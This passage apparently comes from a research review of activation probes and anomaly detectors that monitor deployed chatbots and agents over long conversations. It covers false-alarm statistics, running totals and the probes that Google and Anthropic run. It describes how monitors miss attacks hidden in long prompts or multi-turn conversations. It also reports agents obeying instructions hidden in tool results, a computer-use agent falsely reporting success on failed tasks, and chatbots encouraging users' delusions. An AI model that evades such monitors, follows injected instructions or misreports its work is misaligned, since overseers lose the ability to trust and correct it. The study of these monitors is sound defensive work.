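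When different models debated, Claude Haiku changed little and pulled its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A person with a fixed belief might pull a chatbot in a similar way, though the study included no human users. If harmless conversations also end up in a model's typical region, a trusted set of long conversations would need to cover that region, or the detector would flag the model's normal end state.

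Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, searched replies to real users for eight behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming emotions, encouraging attachment and promising to agree unconditionally. Their detectors use only the text of the replies, and the signal is again chosen in advance. The most precise detector flagged 14.9% of replies in 705 conversations from DelusionEval, a collection of chats linked to delusions, and 1.5% in a random sample from WildChat.

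The flagged behaviours also tended to continue. After a reply that claimed emotions, the next reply was 3.6 times as likely as an average one to do the same. For encouraging attachment, the figure was 7.3. This suggests that flagged replies often come in runs, so an alarm on the first one might still prevent later ones.

But the figures don't prove that one such reply leads to another, because they could partly reflect differences between conversations. Suppose a behaviour occurs at random in half the replies of one conversation in ten, and never in the other nine. It then occurs in 5% of all replies but in 50% of those that follow an earlier instance, even though no reply influences the next. Akpinar and colleagues also stress that these behaviours are risk factors, and that nobody has yet established which patterns predict harm to users.

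### Showing drift to the user

A service could show the drift to the user instead of sending an alarm to the operator. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested this with 246 people. Participants first chatted with Llama 3.1 8B for ten minutes without a display. In a second ten-minute chat, some still had no display, some saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and others saw a chart that changed after every message.

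The chart showed six traits that the researchers had chosen: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. For each trait, they subtracted the average activations of replies that expressed its opposite from those of replies that expressed the trait. If v is the resulting direction and a is the activation vector at the last token of the user's message, the score is

s = (a · v) ÷ ‖v‖².

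The score is available before the model starts to reply, so it could give some warning. The live chart also highlighted the trait that had changed most since the previous turn.

After the chat, participants rated the model on each trait. People who saw either chart gave ratings closer to the activation scores than people who saw none, by about 0.36 standard deviations. People with the live chart gave ratings closer to the average score over the conversation than people with the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations. They were not significantly better at judging the model's final state, which matters more for noticing drift. People without a chart became more confident that they could predict the model, although their ratings were no more accurate.

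These results have limited bearing on safety because participants were counted as accurate when they agreed with the activation scores, which the charts displayed. One participant ignored the live chart and gave the model the highest possible rating for empathy, while its activation score averaged −0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error, although the model's replies read as supportive. The score may have reflected something not apparent in the text, or it may have been wrong.

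Sycophancy, the trait most relevant to delusions, was also the hardest to change. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, messages intended to make the model more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06 on average. Messages intended to make it more empathetic raised the empathy score by 0.66. Either the model barely became more sycophantic, or the score barely reflected the change. Either way, the study offers little evidence that the chart would warn a user whose chatbot was becoming too agreeable.

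### The missing test

No published study appears to have fitted a detector only to trusted data, run it on real long conversations and measured its lead time, meaning how far ahead of a harmful reply it raises an alarm. SafeDream measured lead time, but with labelled attacks and short, artificial conversations. Lu and colleagues tracked activations over up to 15 turns with simulated users. DelusionEval's conversations involved real users but do not include activations.

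Allan Brooks's conversations were with ChatGPT, and outside researchers can't record its activations. They could replay such a transcript through an open model, as Lampinen and colleagues did with other conversations. But that model wouldn't have written the replies, so its activations might not show any change in the process that led ChatGPT to encourage the delusion. A company that runs a chatbot could avoid this problem by testing a detector on its own model and logs, with suitable protection for users' privacy.

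Researchers would also have to define where the harm begins. SafeDream's average lead time on one benchmark changed by more than three turns between its loosest and strictest definitions, even though the attacks had a fairly clear goal. A delusion that grows over weeks has no obvious first harmful reply, so a fair test would report lead times for several definitions, chosen before anyone looked at the anomaly scores.

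The harmless comparison set should include long, emotional conversations in which the model behaved well, because ordinary therapy-like talk also moves models along the Assistant Axis. A second detector should use only the text of the user's latest message. If it flagged harmful replies just as early with as few false alarms, there would be little reason to read the activations.

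## What monitors on deployed models show

Google and Anthropic already use activation monitors on live systems, but the ones they have described look for specified kinds of misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. Their results are useful evidence on running costs, long inputs and false alarms. However, because these monitors were trained on examples of the harms they detect, the results don't show how many unforeseen failures a detector fitted only to normal traffic would catch.

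### Why probes missed attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained supervised probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini, though the error rates below come from test sets, not live traffic. These requests are hard to detect because they can look much like questions from someone defending a network.

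With one exception, the probes had no long prompts in their training data. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by surrounding a short request with code from public repositories, so almost all the text in a long attack was harmless.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ,

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the activation vector at token j and w is the direction the probe has learned. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 4.5. With 899,900 other tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The real probe missed 99.1% of long attacks.

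An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but a long prompt can still dilute a harmful request. If each token of the request gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token one. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed 87.9% of the attacks. They attribute its trouble with long prompts to too many alarms, but these results fit dilution better.

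Their MultiMax design takes the highest token score instead of an average. It does this for several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the results:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the activation vector after a small neural network has processed it and vₕ contains the weights for head h. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe, trained with attention weights and then switched to the maximum, caught every long attack but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

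The compromise design they selected for further tests takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average as the score. A single odd token has less effect than under MultiMax, and text outside the highest-scoring window can't dilute the score.

The table shows false-alarm rates per prompt for long inputs and per conversation for multi-turn ones. The harmless conversations were all about cybersecurity.

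| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, conversations | Missed attacks, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
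| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing how the probe combines tokens gave similar results at a much lower cost.

An anomaly detector that scores a whole conversation must also either average the scores of the turns or take the highest one. The windowed design might help, but its low false-alarm rate on long prompts was measured on coding requests padded with more code. The rate could be quite different for a long conversation about grief.

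### Harder results on conversations

The multi-turn attacks began with harmless or ambiguous cybersecurity questions and became openly malicious over several turns, while the harmless conversations contained no malicious requests. The selected probe missed 26.3% of the attacks even though its training data included multi-turn examples. Training a probe on synthetic conversations like these therefore doesn't guarantee good results on new ones.

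The false-alarm rates for conversations are also imprecise. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test contained only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the selected probe flagged seven of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

When setting the threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. These weights are reasonable for a service in which attacks are rare. However, choosing them requires labelled attacks and a decision about which harmless topics are close to the harm, and an operator looking for unforeseen failures has neither.

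The study also does not report lead times. The researchers tested monitors on inputs and did not examine whether a probe could flag a reply partway through. The attacks ended in an explicit malicious request, so a monitor could succeed by recognising that request without detecting any earlier drift.

### A cheap monitor followed by a costly one

A company can tolerate more alarms from a probe if a more accurate monitor checks them before anything happens to the user. Kramár and colleagues paired their probe with a Gemini model that reads the text and follows a written instruction to detect misuse. The pair uses two thresholds:

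- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, treat the input as harmless;
- if it is at or above the upper threshold, treat it as an attack;
- if it is between them, ask the Gemini model.

When the probe referred about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two monitors together had a lower error than either alone. A pairing that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input also had a lower error than Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Referring too many inputs made the results worse, because Flash also makes mistakes.

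Anthropic independently arrived at a similar design, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to read prompts and replies. It refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, added a probe that reads activations from every layer while Claude writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained as a classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

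z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. At those rates, the system would flag roughly one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sent to the classifier.

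These are flag rates rather than false-alarm rates, since some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. But if nearly all traffic was harmless, the false-alarm rate can't have been much above 0.05% per query. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier system's 0.38%, although their comparison of systems gives 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a two-stage system without probes. The probe's clearest advantage is that it reduces computation, as the new system needed about an eighth as much as the two-stage system without probes.

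Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. Computing a Mahalanobis distance at one layer with 4,096 dimensions would take about 34 million operations, still less than 0.5% of the classifier's operations. Computation is therefore unlikely to be the reason simple anomaly detectors aren't used in live services.

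### What Anthropic's probes are trained to recognise

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on labelled exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 1,700 hours of testing, people hired to break the system made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. This is strong evidence that the system catches the harm it was built to detect, even when attackers disguise their requests, but it is not evidence about harms outside the training data.

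The training also discourages early alarms. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later gives weapons advice. With ordinary training, a probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a 50% chance of harm. Anthropic's method puts very little weight on tokens the probe already rates as harmless, so the score can stay low until the harmful text appears. It also averages scores over 16 tokens, so a single spike is less likely to set off an alarm. Both choices help a system that may block a reply at any moment, but they make the probe a poor test of how far in advance harm can be detected.

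One result suggests that activations provide information that the text classifiers didn't use. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores differed more from a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores differed from each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. However, the probe raised more alarms on harmless scientific requests.

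Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses probes to detect such misuse while Claude generates a reply, and Cyber Security News reports that it developed six of these probes for Claude Opus 4.6. They also look for a kind of misuse chosen in advance.

Even when the overall rate of false alarms is low, some of them can be odd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filters switched the conversation to a less capable model. The same question later got a normal reply. It's unclear whether a probe or another filter was responsible, but the case resembles Chen and colleagues' finding that thresholds worked unevenly, with a few kinds of harmless text producing most of the false alarms.

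### Checking an alarm about an unforeseen failure

An anomaly detector could replace the probe in front of a monitor that uses more compute, and that monitor would filter out many alarms caused by harmless novelty. On Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged 5% of harmless replies and 45.7% of harmful ones. If the second monitor dismissed 99% of the harmless replies flagged by such a detector, only 0.05% of all harmless replies would still raise an alarm.

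The catch rate depends on whether the second monitor can detect the type of harm. The pair catches 41% of replies with a familiar kind of harm if the second monitor confirms 90% of those flagged, but only 9% of replies with an unforeseen kind if it confirms 20% of those flagged. A second monitor that covers only weapons and hacking would probably not confirm a flagged conversation in which the chatbot is encouraging a delusion.

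*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader monitor from Anthropic that might help. After each reply, the system asks Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review it, then gives a one-sentence reason. The system reuses stored computation from the conversation, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few extra tokens.

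On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier may itself miss harmful conversations, so the true catch rate could be lower. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so a general instruction to look for harm can apparently catch some things that narrower monitors don't.

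Self-assessment relies on the model's judgement and has no trusted set, so it isn't an anomaly detector. Its stated purpose is also to detect misuse by users. When a model encourages a user's delusion, the user may have asked for nothing harmful, and the model would have to recognise its own mistake to flag the conversation. The assessment also comes after the reply. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system covers a large share of Claude's traffic but only flags conversations for review, leaving other safeguards to block harmful requests.

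### Turning activations into text for a reviewer

If the automatic monitors can't resolve an alarm, a person may have to, and an anomaly score alone gives that person little information. Anthropic has been developing tools that could help by translating activations into text.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One turns an activation vector a into a written description, and the other produces an approximation â of the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making â close to a. A description that leaves out important information should make the reconstruction worse. Unlike a probe, the tool doesn't need labelled examples of a particular behaviour.

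The researchers used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. Claude refused, and its written reasoning didn't mention that the situation might be a test. But the tool's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. This suspicion may have been a reason for Claude's refusal.

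Anthropic expects monitors that inspect activations directly to become more important. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text is a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

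Written descriptions of activations could also help a reviewer judge an anomaly flag, though the work on natural language autoencoders did not test this use. Suppose a detector flags turn 40 of a conversation about mathematics. If the description is that the user has switched to Welsh, the reviewer can probably dismiss the flag. If it is that the user wants confirmation of a great discovery and the reply should avoid disappointing them, the reviewer has a reason to read the earlier turns. Comparing the description with those from similar trusted conversations would help show whether that emphasis on pleasing the user is unusual.

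A convincing description might still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, though their tests suggest that the descriptions become more informative. The risk may be greater for flagged conversations, since a tool trained mostly on ordinary activations could do worse on unusual ones. A reviewer who sees a large reconstruction error would at least know not to rely on the description.

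A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a description is complete either. In the earlier example of a model that approves a budget without checking it, the missing check added only 25 to a squared distance of about 4,000. A description could omit the missing check and still let the second model reconstruct more than 99% of the squared deviation from normal. The reviewer would then read an accurate account of a conversation about budgets but wouldn't learn that the model had skipped the check.

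## Counting false alarms over turns and conversations

A monitor that scores every reply has many chances to raise a false alarm in the same conversation. If each harmless turn has a chance p of setting one off, and the turns are independent, the chance that n turns all pass without an alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per conversation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate per turn | 10 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
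|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

To flag only 1% of harmless 50-turn conversations, a monitor can raise a false alarm on only about 0.02% of turns, or one in 5,000. Most of the catch rates in earlier sections were measured at a false-alarm rate of 5% per prompt or reply.

Turns in one conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so their false alarms probably cluster. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence:

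p ≤ rate per conversation ≤ np (or 1, if np is larger).

The false alarm rate per conversation equals the per-turn rate p if a conversation that sets off one false alarm sets one off at every turn, and np if no conversation of n turns sets off more than one. At 5% per turn, the rate for ten-turn conversations could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so an operator has to measure it on whole conversations. The target of 0.02% per turn keeps the rate for 50-turn conversations at or below 1% in either case, because 50 × 0.02% is 1%.

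In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one AI agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, and a supervised probe read the second agent's activations before each output. On Qwen3-32B, with a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless outputs, the probe caught 82% of the outputs that leaked the secret. But stopping the agent at the first alarm would have halted most of the harmless episodes.

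Extra turns also inflate a detector's catch rate. Suppose a detector flags 5% of turns at random, and the first harmful reply comes at turn 20. In 62% of such conversations, the detector will flag at least one of the 19 earlier turns by chance, often long before the harm.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, allow for this by comparing each detector with random alarms that have the same false-alarm rate. They also set thresholds by the share of healthy replies that raise any alarm, rather than the share of tokens. They tested supervised probes on three open models that sometimes fall into repetition loops. When 5% of healthy replies were allowed to raise an alarm, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop on Apertus and Llama 3.1, but after the loop had begun on Mistral.

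AUROC was a poor guide to which probes would warn early. Even a rule that flagged only the last token of a reply that hit the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping reply ran to the limit, but its flag always came too late to be a warning. These were single replies, but a conversation monitor needs the same two safeguards.

### How a high AUROC can catch nothing

Gao tested monitors on a Qwen2.5-7B agent that read tool results containing hidden instructions. The monitors had to predict, from the agent's next step, whether it would carry out those instructions. Each test case contained ten attempts at the same task, and the false-alarm limit applied to the whole case.

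One monitor, which averaged activations over the agent's whole input, had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts. With its threshold fixed in advance for a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. With only 38 cases, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 8%.

The AUROC compares one attempt with another, whereas the threshold had to exceed the highest score among the safe attempts in nearly every case. The highest of ten scores is usually well above a typical score. Gao's later analysis of a monitor that read only the visible text fits this explanation. At the 5% limit, the monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases with one attempt per case and 5% with ten. The 36% figure is rough because it comes from only 14 unsafe cases.

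If the operator limits false alarms per conversation, the threshold has to exceed the highest anomaly score in nearly every harmless conversation. That maximum tends to rise with the number of turns, so a slightly unusual turn that would exceed a threshold set for short conversations may fall below one set for long conversations.

The detector with the highest AUROC can even be the wrong choice. In a separate test on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao trained a probe to do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its catch rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. But training for a 5% limit lowered the catch rate at that limit from 72% to 57%.

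### How many harmless conversations to collect

An operator can set a threshold from harmless conversations alone by scoring m of them and using the highest score. Suppose the aim is to flag at most a share α of harmless conversations. The threshold is too low only if all m scores happened to fall outside the top α of harmless scores, which has a chance of (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% confident that this hasn't happened, the operator needs

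(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − α).

| Limit on false alarms per conversation | Harmless conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is stricter than the earlier rule that a threshold set at the highest of 9,999 trusted scores gives a false-alarm chance of at most 1 in 10,000. That figure is an average over all the sets of trusted conversations an operator might have collected, and an unlucky set would give a higher rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) offers both a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds with high probability.

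The conversations have to be independent. Three thousand turns from 75 conversations count as 75 examples, because turns from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. According to the table, a service that wants to limit false alarms to 0.1% of 40-turn conversations needs about 3,000 complete conversations, and someone has to check that they are harmless.

These are minimum numbers. Collecting more harmless cases allows a lower threshold, which catches more harm under the same false-alarm limit. For a 5% limit, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score with 100 harmless cases, and at the twelfth-highest with the 372 in the refusal test. This moved the threshold from the top 2% of scores to roughly the top 3%.

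In another of Gao's tests, on an agent using a web browser, only 23 independent harmless examples were available. That was too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of even 10% or less, so the procedure set no threshold and raised no alarms, although the monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

All of this assumes that new conversations come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold. In the tests with hidden instructions, two monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm limit flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of the 75 cases with safe attempts. If the distribution had not changed, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been less than 0.2%. The test used different tasks from the calibration set, which was apparently enough to double the false alarms.

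### Running totals

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* defines a class of failures in which every turn stays below a per-turn threshold but the accumulated history reveals the risk. A running total across turns can detect these failures.

The usual version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which SafeDream used. At each turn it adds the score, minus an allowance k for ordinary variation, to a running total that never falls below zero.

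For example, suppose the scores of harmless turns are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When a conversation starts to go wrong, the average rises to 1. To limit false alarms to about 5% of harmless 50-turn conversations, a threshold on single turns has to be 3.08. After the change, each turn has only a 1.9% chance of exceeding that threshold, so detection takes 54 turns on average. A running total with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 5 has roughly the same false-alarm rate and detects the change in about ten turns.

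The running total does worse on a brief but extreme anomaly. A single score of 4 exceeds the per-turn threshold but adds only 3.5 to the total. An operator could use both alarms, as long as the two together stay within the false-alarm limit.

According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), any detector has a theoretical minimum delay at a given false-alarm rate, and CUSUM approaches it. Getting that close requires knowing how scores are distributed before and after the change. The distribution after an unforeseen failure is unknown, so k and the choice of score are partly guesses.

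### CURA's results on computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a running total on an agent that attempted 361 desktop computer tasks. The agent completed 290 and failed 71, but reported success in 64 of the failures. CURA uses the agent's visible behaviour, not its activations. At each step it adds up six signals, including the number of tokens written, how surprising the next screen is and how often the agent's reasoning includes phrases like "not working".

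The researchers fitted CURA's models of normal behaviour and set its alarm threshold using only successful tasks. In that respect CURA resembles an anomaly detector, though people chose the signals and decided which direction counted as suspicious. The false-alarm limit applies to a whole task, however many steps it takes.

| Limit on false alarms per task | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median steps from alarm to end of task |
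|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 |

These rates come from the successful tasks that set the threshold. When the researchers repeatedly held out some of those tasks for testing, CURA caught 24%, 41% and 56% of failures at the three limits, and its average false-alarm rate stayed within each limit. A simpler running count of tokens caught 27%, 34% and 38%. CURA's extra signals helped at the two looser limits but not at the strictest one, which is closest to what a large chat service would need.

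The last column of the table counts back from the end of the task, so it differs from lead time as defined for conversations. The agent may have made its decisive mistake before the alarm. CURA did best on long, unproductive attempts. At the 10% limit, it caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that used several applications, but none of the five in document editing and media playback, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. A chatbot that encourages a delusion may seem just as confident, although its activations could still differ.

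### Tests that stay valid at every turn

A running total can be difficult to use on conversations with no fixed length, because it will eventually raise a false alarm if harmless scores always have some chance of pushing it over the threshold. Engineers therefore often describe such detectors by their average run length, the average time to a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) warn in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that this average can be high even when many false alarms come early. For example, a detector that raised a false alarm at turn 1 in half of conversations and at turn 1,999 in the rest would have an average run length of 1,000 turns.

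Betting-style tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The detector first converts each score into a p-value, which is roughly the share of harmless scores that are at least as high. It then places an imaginary bet that the p-value will be low. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it each turn by, for instance,

f(p) = 0.5 ÷ √p.

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and one of 1 halves it. The average of f over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, so the bet is fair, meaning that the capital isn't expected to grow if nothing unusual is happening.

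The mathematician Jean Ville proved that the chance of such a capital ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An alarm that goes off when the capital reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per conversation, even if the detector checks after every turn and the conversation never ends. Three successive p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04 would raise the capital from 1 to 5, then 12.5, then about 31, and set off the alarm.

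Kumar and colleagues also tried a betting version of CURA. Its false-alarm rate was 9.7%, within the 10% limit. It raised alarms earlier than the running total did, but detected fewer failures.

The simplest betting tests work especially poorly when a conversation goes wrong only after a long normal stretch, because the detector usually loses capital while nothing is wrong. With the bet above, 30 harmless turns would typically reduce the capital to about 0.003. It would then have to grow by a factor of more than 6,000 to reach 20.

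Bhattacharyya and Ramdas solve this by starting a new bet at every turn and dividing the false-alarm limit among the bets. In their theory, the delay in detecting a change grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, whereas with a standard betting test it can grow in proportion to that time. In the simulations where the change came latest, their method detected it about 350 times as fast as the standard test. They tested artificial data rather than conversations, but a chat monitor could use the same approach.

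Some tests also require examples of failure. *E-valuator* (2025) checks an agent's scores at every step with a controlled false-alarm rate, but the test depends on the score distributions from both correct and incorrect runs. An operator looking for unforeseen failures has data only from correct runs.

### When harmless conversations drift

Betting tests usually assume that, when nothing is wrong, the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. If harmless conversations tend to score higher at turn 40 than at turn 1, the scores are not exchangeable and the guarantee on false alarms no longer holds. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that such tests raise an alarm at any departure from independent draws from one distribution, harmful or not.

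A running total relies on a similar assumption. Yan and colleagues expect SafeDream's total to stay near zero when nothing is wrong, which requires scores in harmless conversations to keep roughly the same average. Suppose that average rises by just 0.02 standard deviations per turn in the earlier example with k = 0.5. After turn 25 the average exceeds k and the total tends to grow, so most harmless conversations would set off an alarm by turn 50.

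Comparing each turn with trusted conversations at the same turn removes the average drift, but the turns still aren't independent. If a user writes in Welsh throughout a 40-turn conversation and the trusted conversations are in English, every turn may have a low p-value. The detector would count one harmless difference as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

A threshold set on whole conversations avoids this problem. The operator runs the detector on each harmless conversation, records the highest running total, and chooses a threshold that few of these totals exceed. The turns can drift and depend on each other to any degree, provided that new conversations vary in the same way as the calibration ones. If the harmless totals vary widely, though, the threshold has to be high and the catch rate falls.

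Even this guarantee fails when the conversations change. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled. A chat service that updates its model or attracts a new group of users could have a similar increase, and would have to recalibrate.

*WATCH* (2025) proposes betting tests that adapt to mild changes in the inputs and still respond quickly to harmful ones. These tests could reduce false alarms from gradual, harmless drift. But like a threshold that follows recent scores, they could also adapt to a chatbot that slowly becomes too agreeable.

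Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor harm more directly. Their method tracks a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and raises an alarm only when there is strong statistical evidence that performance has worsened by more than a chosen tolerance. It remains valid while the data drift, but someone has to label at least some of the outputs. A service could have reviewers grade a random sample of conversations to learn whether its model was getting worse in general, but this would rarely reveal in time that a particular conversation was about to go wrong.

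### Quality signals that missed a collapse

A long conversation can also look steady while the model is failing. Şenol tested whether measures of output quality would have given early warning of the collapse in accuracy within the first 20 or so turns of the 100-turn tasks. No measure did so reliably across models.

For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed. A measure of whether successive reasoning steps contradicted each other changed only from 0.54 to 0.47. Agreement between final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Şenol suggests that a model can reason coherently and repeatedly from a wrong record of the task.

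Şenol also tested detectors on the conversations where a correct summary replaced the history, because accuracy there fell only when the questions became harder. In a later analysis, a running total of the reasoning measure detected 5 of 18 such changes for GPT-4o-mini, 5 of 18 for Llama 3 70B and 8 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. When this alarm and an accuracy-based alarm both went off, the accuracy alarm usually came first for Llama and Gemma.

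One conversation also contains limited evidence. Suppose a monitor averages accuracy over m conversations and the last W turns of each. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the drop in accuracy has to be at least

(1.64σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) ÷ √(mW),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. With an initial accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop in one conversation is 24 percentage points. It rises to 38 points if the monitor checks at every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% among those checks. Pooling 18 conversations lowers that to 9 points, but a pooled alarm doesn't identify which conversation is in trouble.

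This calculation applies to right-or-wrong answers, and a chat service doesn't usually know which answers are right. A detailed activation score might contain more information per turn. Şenol did not test activations, so the results don't rule out that they could give an early warning. The results do show that steady, coherent replies are poor evidence that a long conversation is going well.

### A million conversations

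Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 100 are heading for serious harm. A detector catches 60% of those and has a false-alarm rate of 5% per conversation. It correctly flags 60 conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is about 50,000. A reviewer would have to read, on average, more than 800 flagged conversations to find one that was heading for serious harm.

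Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the false flags to about 1,000. If the catch rate stayed at 60%, there would be 17 false flags for each true one. But a higher threshold will probably miss more harmful conversations. If harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 60% at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 12% at 0.1%. The service would then catch 12 of the 100 harmful conversations and raise about 1,000 false flags, or roughly 86 for each true one.

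The figure of 100 in a million is invented, and the result depends heavily on which problems the service wants to find. For example, Akpinar and colleagues' most precise text detector flagged 1.5% of replies in a random sample of real chats for behaviours such as claiming emotions or encouraging attachment. If that were the true rate, a detector that caught 60% of these replies and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about five false alarms for each true one.

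That ratio is much more manageable, but these behaviours are only risk factors, and most of the flagged replies may have harmed nobody. The text detector also makes mistakes. An operator looking for the few conversations that end in a crisis faces odds closer to those in the first example.

### What to do with an alarm

The false-alarm rate a service can accept depends on what an alarm does. The table uses the 50,000 false alarms from the example and assumes a person needs five minutes to review a conversation.

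| Response | Cost of 50,000 false alarms | Can it prevent the first harmful reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation | Storage, and some loss of privacy if staff read the logs | No |
| Run a second automatic check | 50,000 extra checks | Yes, if the service holds the reply until the check finishes |
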